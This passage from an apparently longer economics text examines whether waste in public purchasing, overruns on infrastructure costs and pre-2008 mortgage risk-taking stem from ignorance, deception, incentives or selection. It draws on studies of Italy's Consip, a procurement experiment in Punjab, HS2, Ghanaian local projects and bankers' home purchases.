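Bandiera and colleagues found that some public bodies paid systematically more than others for equivalent goods, and that this depended on the type of institution. In an earlier draft under the same title, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) reported that central administration bodies, such as ministries, paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies, such as universities, with local governments in between. This pattern alone does not show whether ministries were more corrupt or only more constrained by rules.

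### Who switches to a cheaper deal

In 2000 Italy set up a national purchasing agency, Consip. It negotiated deals in which a supplier promised to deliver a product at a fixed price to any public body that asked for it. Each deal covered one kind of good and lasted 15 months on average, often with a gap before the next one.

The central administration had to use these deals from 2000 to 2002, and all public bodies had to use them in 2003. In 2004 and 2005 their use was optional. Even when the deals were compulsory, a body could buy elsewhere by declaring that Consip's product did not meet its needs. After Consip had entered a market, ministries still made 47 percent of their purchases elsewhere and universities 80 percent, partly because deals had expired. Because officials had a real choice, their decisions are some evidence of their motives.

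Suppose that two public bodies each pay 120 euros for an office chair, and Consip begins to offer the same chair for 100. In one of them nobody profits from the high price. The buyer has simply not found a cheaper supplier. If this body switches to Consip, it saves 20 euros a chair and nobody there loses anything. In the other body, the supplier secretly passes 15 of the 120 euros to the official who places the order. If he switches, the public saves 20 euros and he loses his 15, so he stays with his supplier. (A body that already pays 100 has no particular reason to do either.)

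The bodies that pay the most should be the most likely to buy from Consip if most overpayment is passive waste, and the least likely if most of it goes into bribes. In Italy the central administration paid the most and was also the most likely to buy from Consip. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that differences in price were mainly due to passive waste, which made up 83 percent of the waste overall. This is an average, and the waste in any one body could be entirely of one kind.

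Like the test that looks at insiders' own investments, this method relies on what people did. An official who takes bribes will not admit it in a survey, but researchers can see where he buys chairs.

### How far to trust the 83 percent

The inference can go wrong in both directions. A corrupt official might switch to Consip because its prices were public and refusing would look suspicious, and his earlier overpayment would then look like passive waste. An official who was too busy to look for a cheap supplier may also have been too busy to read Consip's catalogue. He would go on paying 120 euros, and his honest neglect would look like active waste.

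The law also makes the pattern harder to interpret. Lotti and colleagues point out that the central administration may have bought more from Consip partly because it was required to for longer than anyone else. The obligation was easy to evade, but an official who didn't care either way would probably have complied.

Some of the apparent waste may also have paid for better products. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that public bodies saved 28 percent by buying through Consip. Lotti and colleagues argue that Consip's arrival also lowered the prices other buyers paid, which biased this estimate downward. Correcting for that raised the estimated saving to as much as 37 percent, but it fell to 20 percent when they also accounted for brands.

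A larger problem is that the estimate covers only standard goods, whose prices anyone can look up. An official who wants bribes has better opportunities in purchases such as large construction projects, where costs are hard to compare and often overrun for disputed reasons. Corruption could also have moved to such purchases once Consip took over the buying of chairs and paper, and data on those goods would not reveal it.

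This could happen on a large scale because central deals long covered only a small part of public purchasing. OCPI, a research centre on Italian public finances, puts their share at 7.4 percent in 2014 and, based on a forecast, 24.7 percent in 2023. The 83 percent figure therefore cannot be applied to Italian public spending as a whole.

In the early 2000s, Italian public bodies could avoid central purchasing by making a declaration. When it later became harder to avoid, many resisted. Castellani, Decarolis and Rovigatti studied all Italian public contracts awarded between 2015 and 2017 and found that administrations that expected to lose the right to buy for themselves brought their purchases forward. They also split contracts into lots small enough to fall below the thresholds for central purchasing and, where they had a choice, joined the smallest type of central purchasing body.

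This behaviour shows that officials valued their independence, but not why. Some may have been protecting bribes. Others may have wanted to keep a local supplier who repaired the printers quickly, or may have expected to find a lower price themselves. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, notes that a municipality may buy standard goods outside the central deals if it can prove that it found better terms.

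### Passive waste and ignorance

Even if the 83 percent figure were exactly right, it would not measure how much waste comes from cognitive limits. Waste is passive when the official gains nothing from the high price, and it can have many causes. One official does not know what a laptop should cost. Another knows, but needs so many signatures that suppliers charge extra for the trouble. A third avoids a cheap new supplier because she would be blamed if the chairs broke. A fourth could find a better price in an afternoon but has no reason to, since any savings go back to the treasury.

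Of the four officials, only the one who doesn't know the price overpays for lack of knowledge. The one who fears blame and the one who doesn't bother have conflicting incentives, since overpaying keeps them safe or saves them effort. But all four would be glad to switch to Consip, because it saves them work and gives them somebody else to blame, so the method counts all of their waste as passive. If the estimate is right, cognitive limits account for at most 83 percent of the waste in these goods, and conflicting incentives for at least 17 percent.

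Lotti and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of knowledge. They found that after Consip entered a market, the prices paid by public bodies that still bought for themselves fell by 22 percent on average. These buyers may have learned what to ask for from Consip's published prices. They may also have been able to get better prices from their suppliers by threatening to switch to Consip.

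The threat works only while a deal is running, but prices did not go back up when deals expired. They stayed lower for at least 11 quarters after Consip's arrival, more than twice as long as the average deal lasted. The savings also came mostly from complex goods whose proper price is hard to judge, such as laptops and projectors, and much less from paper or desks. Lotti and colleagues concluded that information was the main cause of the savings.

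They also found that the savings came from bodies that had paid the most before Consip's arrival, and took this to mean that competent buyers had little left to learn. That result is weak evidence on its own, because bodies that paid unusually high prices in one period would tend to pay less in the next by chance alone. But the savings also appeared mainly among bodies that had bought small quantities, and so had little experience, a pattern that is harder to explain by chance.

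However, a published price also makes bribes harder to hide, as Lotti and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who knows that Consip paid 900 euros for a laptop will ask why a town council paid 1,400. This effect would also last after a deal expired, and it would probably be stronger for laptops than for paper, because anyone can already spot an inflated price for paper. Ignorance and corruption would therefore produce much the same pattern. This may not matter much to a finance ministry that only wants lower prices, since publishing prices helps against both.

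### Officers and auditors in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people. The experiment changed procurement officers' rewards and their authority separately. When a teacher needs pens, for example, a procurement officer usually collects three quotes, orders from the cheapest supplier and takes the paperwork to the district office of the Accountant General, a federal agency. Auditors there must approve the purchase before the supplier is paid. They can always delay approval by asking for another document, which gives them power over the officers.

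The officers were much more likely to say that incomplete paperwork would seriously harm their careers than that overpaying would. This is a multitasking problem. An auditor can easily check whether a file is complete, but not whether the price was good, so officers take more care over the file. The resulting waste is passive, since nobody pockets anything, but the officers are responding to their incentives and may know that they are overpaying.

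In 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of them took part. One group received performance pay, for which a committee ranked its officers twice a year by the value for money they had achieved. Over the year, the top 7.5 percent earned a bonus of two months' salary, the next 22.5 percent one month's, the next 45 percent half a month's and the rest nothing.

Officers in another group received more autonomy. Each got 100,000 rupees (about US$1,000) in cash to spend without the auditors' prior approval, although the auditors could still examine the spending after the financial year ended. For other purchases, the finance department sent out a checklist of the documents that auditors were allowed to demand. A third group received both the autonomy and the performance pay, and the remaining offices carried on as before.

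The team recorded more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods over two years, and made random visits to check that the goods matched their descriptions. In the second year, when all the changes were in force, officers with more autonomy paid about 9 percent less than those in the comparison group, whether or not they also received performance pay. They bought the same quantity and quality of goods. Performance pay alone lowered prices by 3 percent, which could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the bonuses earned a return of 45 percent, because the saving applied to a large amount of spending.

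Bandiera and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each officer and auditor is either good (serves the public) or bad (corrupt or lazy). In their example, the lowest possible price is 100. A bad officer pays 123 without an auditor and 113 with a good one. A bad auditor raises even a good officer's price to 135, by demanding a bribe or causing delays for which suppliers charge extra. If both are bad, the price is 138. In the model, performance pay makes every officer good, and autonomy removes the auditor. If half of the officers are bad, average prices are as follows:

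| | All auditors good | Half of auditors good | All auditors bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 106.5 | 121.5 | 136.5 |
| Performance pay | 100 | 117.5 | 135 |
| Autonomy | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Autonomy raises the average price by 5 when all the auditors are good, because it removes a useful check, but lowers it by 25 when they are all bad. With bad auditors, performance pay saves only 1.5, because the auditor keeps the price high whatever the officer does.

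To compare the model with the data, the team used the share of each district's purchases that auditors approved only in June as a sign of bad auditing. June is the last month of the financial year, when offices are about to lose whatever they have not spent. Where auditors approved purchases promptly, performance pay lowered prices by 6 percent and autonomy had no effect. Where they held many purchases back until June, autonomy lowered prices by up to 20 percent and performance pay had no effect.

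This fits the model well, but it is weaker evidence than the 9 percent figure. The researchers thought of the comparison only as the results came in. They also did not assign auditors to districts at random, so districts with slow auditors may differ in other ways. They ruled out some of these differences, such as officers submitting their bills late.

The experiment also does not separate active waste from passive waste. An auditor who waits until June may be holding out for a bribe from an officer whose budget is about to lapse, or he may just be slow. The researchers say their measure captures both. The fall in prices does not prove that the officers were honest, either. In the model, autonomy lowers prices even if officers are as corrupt as auditors, because one person takes a bribe instead of two.

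The officers with more autonomy got better prices although nobody had taught them how to buy. Either they already knew how, or their prices had been high for reasons unrelated to skill, such as suppliers charging more because they expected to be paid late. Officers also spent more time on purchasing when they had more autonomy and slow auditors. The team roughly estimates that changes in officers' time explain 62 percent of autonomy's effect on prices. More training would not have removed this part of the waste.

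But the autonomy group did receive one piece of information, the checklist. Officers in the comparison group ranked unclear demands from the auditors among the three most important reasons the government got poor value. Some of the 9 percent may therefore come from knowing the rules, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the cash. A group that received only the checklist would have shown the effect of clearer rules alone.

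*Autonomy*, a VoxDev article on the experiment, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous checks after the purchase. Every officer in the experiment, including those in the comparison group, had to record purchases online and could expect a visit from the survey team, so the results don't show that governments should stop auditing. Officers with cash to spend and no such record might behave worse.

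### Inability and unwillingness

In Russia, the prices paid in public purchasing depend heavily on who does the buying. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) compares the prices paid for narrowly defined items across 16 million public purchases. It attributes 39 percent of the variation to the officials and organizations that managed the purchases. Buyers who paid low prices also spent the money better in other respects, so they were not simply accepting worse goods.

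This finding makes it less likely that high prices are mostly the result of bad luck or of rules that bind everyone equally. But it does not show how much of the waste is active, because incompetent and corrupt buyers could both pay too much and accept poor goods, adding to the 39 percent. The differences between buyers affect which policies work. Best and colleagues found that giving domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding improved the results substantially, but only when ineffective officials ran the purchase.

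To tell whether officials could not find the best option or did not want it, we need to know what they expected before they decided. In *Green Waste*, Gaarder, Grindaker and colleagues (2026) studied a large Norwegian programme that subsidized projects to reduce carbon emissions, and compared the reduction expected beforehand from each project with the actual reduction. They calculated that the programme could have achieved the same total reduction at less than half the cost. Its decision-maker could identify the most effective projects in advance but was unwilling to select them.

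Better forecasts would have done little to reduce that waste. But the unwillingness may not have involved private gain. If the programme's managers wanted to spread the money across regions or industries, for example, the cause was a disagreement about what the subsidies were for.

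## Whether cost overruns on public works come from error, deception or selection

Buyers in Italy could compare the price of a chair with what other public bodies had paid. An unbuilt railway has no such price, so a government considering one relies on a cost forecast, often from people who want the railway built. These forecasts are usually too low. Some researchers blame honest mistakes and others blame lies. Two economists have shown that costs would overrun even if every forecaster were honest and the forecasts were right on average.

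### The case that forecasters lie

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the forecast and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The 167 roads, 58 railways and 33 bridges and tunnels were completed between 1927 and 1998 and cost about US$90 billion in total. The paper uses the forecast available when the authorities decided to build, or the closest one that could be found, and adjusts for inflation.

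Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of the projects. Overruns averaged 28 percent overall, 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

The article's subtitle is "Error or Lie?", and its argument for lying works by elimination. If forecasters made honest technical mistakes, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and their mistakes would shrink as methods improved. Neither was true of the sample, in which overruns showed no trend over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also considered optimism bias, the sincere expectation of lower costs or better results than experience warrants, but rejected it as the main cause because they did not believe a whole profession could deceive itself for 70 years. That left strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberately false forecasting to win approval or money.

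The cost data don't show what forecasters intended, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues relied on interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, for direct evidence of lying. Planners, engineers and economists who had worked on public transport projects told Wachs they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted the project to start. This is good evidence that some forecasters lied, but Wachs interviewed too few people to show how common lying was. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

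### When forecasters deceive themselves

Flyvbjerg later gave optimism bias a larger role. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) points out that the executive in charge of a large project often makes such a decision only once in a career. That weakens the earlier argument about learning, because a profession can repeat a mistake for 70 years if its members rarely face the same decision twice.

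People also underestimate when they have nobody to deceive. In one experiment, psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than their realistic estimate. Planners tend to focus on the details of their own project rather than on how similar projects turned out. They also stay too close to the first number they see. For example, estate agents who inspected a house valued it higher when researchers had raised its listing price, although they insisted they had ignored that price.

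In the 2009 account, the likely cause of a bad forecast depends on whether forecasters get quick, clear feedback and whether they gain from being wrong.

| | Little to gain from a false forecast | Much to gain from a false forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | Weather forecasts: little bias | Release dates of computer games: mostly deception |
| Poor feedback | Owners of new small firms: mostly optimism bias | Large railways, factories using new technology: both |

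Owners of small firms are the most convincing example of sincere optimism, because they risk their own money. A third of them consider success certain, though more than 80 percent of such firms fail.

Error and deception can affect the same project. In the 1950s Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted work on the Sydney Opera House to begin before an election that his party might lose. He published a budget of 7 million Australian dollars and told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. The building cost 102 million. According to Kim Utzon, the architect's son, the published budget was an eighth of the real one, which would put the real one at about 56 million. If so, even the people who knew the public figure was false expected little more than half of the final cost.

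Railway forecasts should be more prone than road forecasts to both deception and error. Rail projects often compete with each other for national grants, so their promoters gain from a low forecast, while road agencies typically receive a block of money to divide up. Roads are also more common, so their planners get more practice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the larger overruns on railways to both differences, but comparing railways with roads can't separate their effects. A survey of traffic forecasts for 234 projects provides somewhat better evidence. Respondents named deliberate slanting as a main cause of inaccuracy for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

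Deception and optimism bias call for different remedies. Against deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that the authority proposing a project pay part of any overrun, that private lenders put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, and that outsiders check the forecasts. Against optimism bias, they recommend using records of similar past projects. A planner who already knows the real cost and hides it would learn nothing from those records, although his superiors might.

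### How choosing the cheapest projects produces overruns

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a gap in the argument that honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates. Honest errors do include both across all proposed projects, but researchers can measure actual costs only for completed ones. If governments prefer projects that look cheap, they will choose a disproportionate number whose costs forecasters happened to underestimate.

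Suppose, with invented numbers, that six equally useful roads are competing for money. The forecasters are honest, and their errors add up to zero.

| Road | True cost | Error | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +10 | 80 |
| B | 80 | −20 | 60 |
| C | 100 | −30 | 70 |
| D | 110 | −10 | 100 |
| E | 110 | +20 | 130 |
| F | 130 | +30 | 160 |

A government that can afford two roads picks B and C, which have the lowest cost forecasts. It expects to pay 130 and pays 180, an overrun of 38 percent. If it could afford three, it would add A, expect to pay 210 and pay 250, an overrun of 19 percent. The overrun is larger when the government selects fewer projects. An auditor who looked only at B and C would find that both forecasts were too low and might suspect that the forecasters lied. The forecasts for E and F were too high, but nobody finds out because the government never builds those roads.

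Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who wins an item of uncertain value is usually the one who overestimated it the most.

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to produce forecasts, and used a computer to choose the 100 projects with the highest ratio of forecast benefits to forecast costs. The chosen projects overran by about 15 percent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by around 30 percent when the standard deviation was 50 percent. Average overruns in 21 real studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

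The simulation shows only that this is possible. The two economists assumed the size of the errors, because no one has a record of forecasts and true costs for projects never built. They also assumed that governments choose by forecast costs and benefits, though some studies of real decisions have found little evidence of this. They answer that money is always scarce, so forecast costs almost always have some influence, and that many ideas are dropped before anyone publishes a forecast. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

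Selection could also explain why railways overrun more than roads. If rail projects face more competition for funding, the ones that win it should overrun more, even if their promoters are no more dishonest than road planners.

Optimism bias is a cognitive limit, and strategic misrepresentation comes from conflicting incentives. Selection requires only that forecasts are uncertain. Nobody in the example has a bias or a selfish motive, but the government still ends up with C instead of the cheaper A.

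### Which forecast to compare with the final cost

Some researchers dispute the data behind this debate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, questioned the method, analysis and conclusions of "Error or Lie?". They stress that projects are deliberately changed during design, so a higher final cost need not mean that the original forecast was wrong. The Blue Line light railway in Los Angeles, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argued that the case for optimism bias also rests on flawed methods.

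Flyvbjerg and co-authors replied in 2018 that overruns should be measured from the forecast used to make the decision, since later forecasts could not have informed it. "Error or Lie?" had already answered the point about changes by arguing that promoters routinely leave out foreseeable safety or environmental costs to get a project approved, then add them gradually. But this answer assumes that the promoters foresaw the additions, which is part of what the study set out to show.

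The sampling is also a problem. The researchers used every project for which they could get reliable data. They thought this probably made the overruns look too small, because managers of badly run projects have reason to hide the figures. But it could make the overruns look too large if auditors and scholars, whose studies supplied some of the data, prefer to investigate scandals.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) shows that a researcher will find serious overruns when measuring from an early forecast but almost none when measuring from the last one. Eliasson followed 292 Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan. By the time they were ready for construction, their estimated costs had risen by almost 60 percent on average. After that, they rose by only about 7 percent. In a separate set of 276 completed projects, the final cost exceeded the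 estimate at the government's last decision by 4 percent on average, and the typical project was within 1 percent of that estimate.

Eliasson argues that the early forecast matters more, because the Swedish government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan. Officially the government can drop a project at any of three decision points before construction starts, but in practice the first decision is usually final, and the planners make it before they have settled the design or tested the soil. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can then demand expensive additions, because they know the state will not cancel it.

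Cost increases also varied widely around the 60 percent average. Estimates rose by 20 percent or less for half of the projects, and enormously for a minority. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect the most likely cost, which can be lower than the average cost. If a tunnel has an 80 percent chance of costing 100 and a 20 percent chance of hitting bad rock and costing 200, its most likely cost is 100 but its average cost is 120. An honest engineer who gives the most likely cost will therefore be too low on average. But this can't be the whole explanation, because estimates rose for around 70 percent of the Swedish projects.

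Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration misrepresents costs, because its total budget does not depend on the forecasts for individual projects. He works for the Administration, so he knows its incentives well but isn't a neutral judge of them. He also notes that the government sometimes orders it to include a project before anyone has properly assessed the costs, which gives the project's outside supporters an opportunity to exaggerate.

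### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The original plan continued to Manchester and Leeds. The official cost estimates are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the plan and use different years' prices.

| Year | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Whole network, without trains | £32.7 billion (2011 prices) |
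| 2013 | Whole network, without trains | £42.6 billion (2011 prices) |
| 2015 | Whole network, with trains | £55.7 billion (2015 prices) |
| 2019 | Whole network, with trains | £72–78 billion (2015 prices) |
| 2020 | London to Birmingham only | £35–45 billion (2019 prices) |
| 2026 | HS2 programme after the northern cancellations | £87.7–102.7 billion (mixed prices) |

The planners had not simply forgotten that things go wrong. The 2013 estimate included £14.4 billion for contingencies, about a third of the total.

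The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) puts the latest cost estimate for HS2 at least £35.9 billion above the 2020 estimate, excluding inflation. Even at the low end of the range, the cost has more than doubled. The auditors blame underestimation, inefficient delivery and changes to the scope. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) reports that the government had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, including money for the cancelled northern leg. Infrastructure Intelligence's *HS2 to cost up to £102.7bn* gives 2036 to 2039 for the first trains and 2040 to 2043 for the full route, compared with an earlier target of 2033.

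James Stewart, an infrastructure adviser, reviewed the HS2 rail project for the government and reported in June 2025. He found that politicians had wanted an exceptionally fast railway and had pressed for progress whether or not the design was ready. HS2 Ltd, the state company in charge, committed to major construction contracts before it knew well enough what it wanted built. The Department for Transport lacked some of the skills needed to supervise the company. Trust between the two had broken down, and the department had little confidence in the company's cost and progress figures.

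The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, accepted much of this the following month. In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, Alexander (2025) wrote that the cost estimates had been "overly optimistic" and that construction had begun while designs were still immature. An estimate described as optimistic could be either a sincere mistake or a convenient falsehood.

Stewart's findings fit both explanations of organizational failure. Engineers had not finished designing the railway, so no one could have known its cost, which is a cognitive limit. But people chose to start building anyway, and politicians had something to gain from visible progress. Cahill had hurried the opera house for a similar reason. An early start can cause a huge overrun even if nobody publishes a figure they know to be false.

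It would help to know what warnings ministers received. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, reported on HS2 in 2016, and Parliament authorized the line to Birmingham the next year. The Cabinet Office did not publish the reports until June 2026, and then only in redacted form (*Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2*, 2026).

Selection probably explains less of the overrun on HS2 than it does for a list of competing roads. Between 2015 and 2019 the estimated cost of the whole network rose by about 30 to 40 percent, and in 2020 the government still approved construction to Birmingham. If a rise of that size did not put the project at risk, forecast costs had little influence on the decision by then. That looks more like the premature commitment Eliasson describes in Sweden. But selection may have mattered at the start, when HS2 competed with other uses of the money.

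The people who produced the 2026 estimate have incentives too. HS2 Ltd's new chief executive, Mark Wild, has reason to ask for a budget he can keep to. The government can blame a high figure on its predecessors, and The Construction Index's *HS2 by 2043 for £100bn?* (2026) reports that Alexander blamed them for much of it. The new range may therefore be too high, although earlier HS2 estimates give little reason to expect that.

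The lesson about immature designs is now known, but Britain may be repeating the mistake. *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn* (Young, 2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning about a separate set of rail lines planned for the north of England. After 12 years, the project had a £45 billion budget, which the committee called "decoupled from reality", but no detailed design.

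### Unfinished schools in Ghana

HS2 also suffered because governments changed their minds. Rishi Sunak's government cancelled the line from Birmingham to Manchester in 2023. Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* that by November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was planning to restore it. Where governments have much less money, such changes can leave buildings half finished.

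The political scientist Martin Williams collected data on more than 14,000 small local projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines, for his 2017 article "The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects". About a third of the projects that local governments started were never completed, and these took up nearly a fifth of all local government investment.

Williams's evidence suggests that projects go unfinished because local politicians agree on a set of projects but cannot commit themselves to the same set the following year. He also tested whether officials and contractors stole the money, and whether politicians used projects as patronage, starting them to reward supporters and dropping them when they no longer needed the votes. Neither explanation fitted the pattern of unfinished projects.

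A hypothetical council has three members, from North, South and East, and enough money for two units of work a year. A school or a clinic takes two units. In the first year, North and South outvote East and start a school in each of their villages. Finishing both would use up the second year's money, so East offers South a deal to finish South's school and start one in East. In the third year, South wants a clinic and votes with East to start it and finish East's school. After spending six units, the council has two schools, half a clinic and half a school in North. It could have completed three schools with the same money by building them one at a time, but each member would have worried that the money would run out or the others would change their minds before his turn came.

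All three councillors know what a school costs, and none takes bribes. They disagree about the aim, which is one of the five situations described earlier. A rule that reserves money for unfinished projects would help them, but a better forecast would not. Williams found that the rules attached to local governments' funding can raise completion rates.

His results cover only whether projects were completed. Corruption may still have raised the price or lowered the quality of the schools that the councils finished. The Ghanaian projects were also small, so his findings are weak evidence about why a tunnel costs twice its forecast.

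Swedish governments rarely drop a project, while Ghanaian councils drop too many. Both can be problems because the cost of dropping a project depends on when it happens. Cancelling a road that exists only on paper costs little beyond the planning, but abandoning a school with half its walls built wastes most of the money.

### What past projects can correct

The most popular remedy for overruns is reference class forecasting, which uses the results of comparable past projects to correct a forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe it in five steps. The forecaster picks a group of similar projects, finds out how their costs were distributed, and guesses where the new project falls among them. She then estimates how reliable such guesses have been, and moves her guess towards the group's average, moving it further if they have been less reliable. If she expects a railway to cost $4 billion,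 similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between guesses and results is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. If the correlation were zero, the corrected forecast would be the $7 billion average.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted a simpler version, which adds a percentage based on past overruns to the promoter's estimate. In 2004 reviewers applied it to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for surprises, for a total of about £319 million. Based on 46 earlier rail projects, the reviewers put the cost at £357 million if the client accepted an even chance of an overrun, and at £400 million if it wanted only a 20 percent chance.

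The method does not require anyone to know why past forecasts were too low, because the final costs of earlier projects already include the effects of honest optimism, lies and selection. It is therefore useful to a finance ministry that has to set aside enough money.

However, a promoter who wants to deceive can adapt to the British version. If he knows that the department will add 40 percent to a railway's cost, he can submit £71 million instead of £100 million, and the adjusted total will still be about £100 million. Statistical adjustment alone does not change his incentives, so the department also proposed making local authorities pay at least half of any cost increase within a fixed allowance and all of any increase beyond it.

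Eliasson notes that managers tend to treat an estimate as money they may spend, so a larger budget gives them little reason to look for savings while they stay below it. Some planners have defended low forecasts as a way to keep contractors thrifty. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that false forecasts waste more than they save, because they lead governments to build the wrong projects. If both points are right, a ministry could set aside the realistic sum without telling the project's managers that they can have all of it.

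Studies that Eliasson cites found that overruns fell after Britain introduced the method, and fell sharply after Norway began having outsiders check early estimates. But a higher budget shrinks the overrun even if the project costs the same. To show that taxpayers gained, a study would have to find that projects became cheaper or that governments chose better ones.

Adding the same percentage to the forecast cost of every project of one type cannot improve the choice between them. In the example with six roads, adding 38 percent to each forecast would give the right total for B and C, but they would still look cheaper than A. Using different percentages for roads and railways could help a government choose between a road and a railway.

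To discover that A is the better choice, the government would have to pay for surveys and designs of all three roads and wait for the results before choosing. Eliasson recommends something like this for Sweden, with more projects entering the planning process than the state can afford to build. The surveys would show that A costs 70 and C costs 100, but they would be of little use if a minister had already promised voters C.

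## What American mortgage bankers believed before the 2008 crisis

American mortgage bankers left better evidence of their private expectations than railway promoters did, because they bought houses for themselves while packaging other people's home loans. Their purchases help show whether they recognized the risks they were taking, as was assumed in the count of large bankruptcies, or sincerely expected house prices to hold, as an optimistic planner expects a low cost.

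### How home loans became securities

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money when the borrower stops paying, so it has good reason to check the borrower's income. Before the crisis, many lenders instead sold their loans to investment banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans, divided the right to the repayments into layers called tranches, and sold these to investors. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one looked very safe. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) usually gave it their highest grade, AAA. Banks then pooled the lower tranches of many such securities into new ones, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), most of which also got AAA ratings. Lenders earned money on every loan they sold, whether or not the borrower later repaid it. The rating agencies depended on income from the banks whose securities they rated.

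*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021), a review of the research on this system, reports that the market for mortgage securities without a government agency's guarantee grew from $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion between 2003 and 2007. About 85 percent of the mortgage securities and CDOs started out with a AAA rating. About one in 1,000 company bonds with that rating defaults within five years. The AAA tranches issued in 2007 lost three quarters of their price during the crisis.

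### The bankers' own homes

Bankers' statements are poor evidence of what they believed. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of the insurer AIG, told investors that he could not see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on its mortgage CDOs. The US government had to rescue AIG a year later. Cassano may have believed what he said, but he also had a reason to reassure investors. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which people who issued such securities called them garbage, but these emails may not be typical because lawyers search for incriminating ones.

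Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what people in the mortgage securities business did with their own money. They drew names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas at the start of 2006, until they had 400 people whose homes they could trace in public records. They deliberately included more people from firms that became prominent in the crisis, including 23 from Washington Mutual and nine from Lehman Brothers. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who bought, sold and priced these securities. Middle managers like these made many of the important decisions and were closer to the housing market than their chief executives.

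Neither control group had inside knowledge of the mortgage market. The first was 400 equity analysts who studied large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and, like the managers, earned more during the boom. This matters because a banker with a large bonus may buy a house even if he thinks prices are too high. The second group was 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

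Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold homes before prices fell, which Cheng and colleagues call market timing. But moving is expensive, and even someone who recognizes a bubble may not know when it will burst. A cautious manager would at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one between 2004 and 2006. This test of caution leaves out first homes, because people often buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of the market.

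| | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes bought and moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The managers sold less and bought more than either control group. The difference in buying was greatest in 2005. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the managers made 6.8 more such purchases per 100 homeowners that year than the analysts, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also made 3.7 more than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

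The last row of the table compares each group's returns with what it would have earned by keeping the homes it owned in 2000. Buying and selling lowered all three groups' returns. After adjusting for age, it lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. The managers also did worse than the lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Two comparisons within the data make it even less likely that the managers secretly knew how bad the loans were. In Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York, the managers also led the analysts in home buying by a wider margin, although that comparison rests on only 52 people. Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities should have been the most likely to know, yet they did about 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers whose firms invested in those securities.

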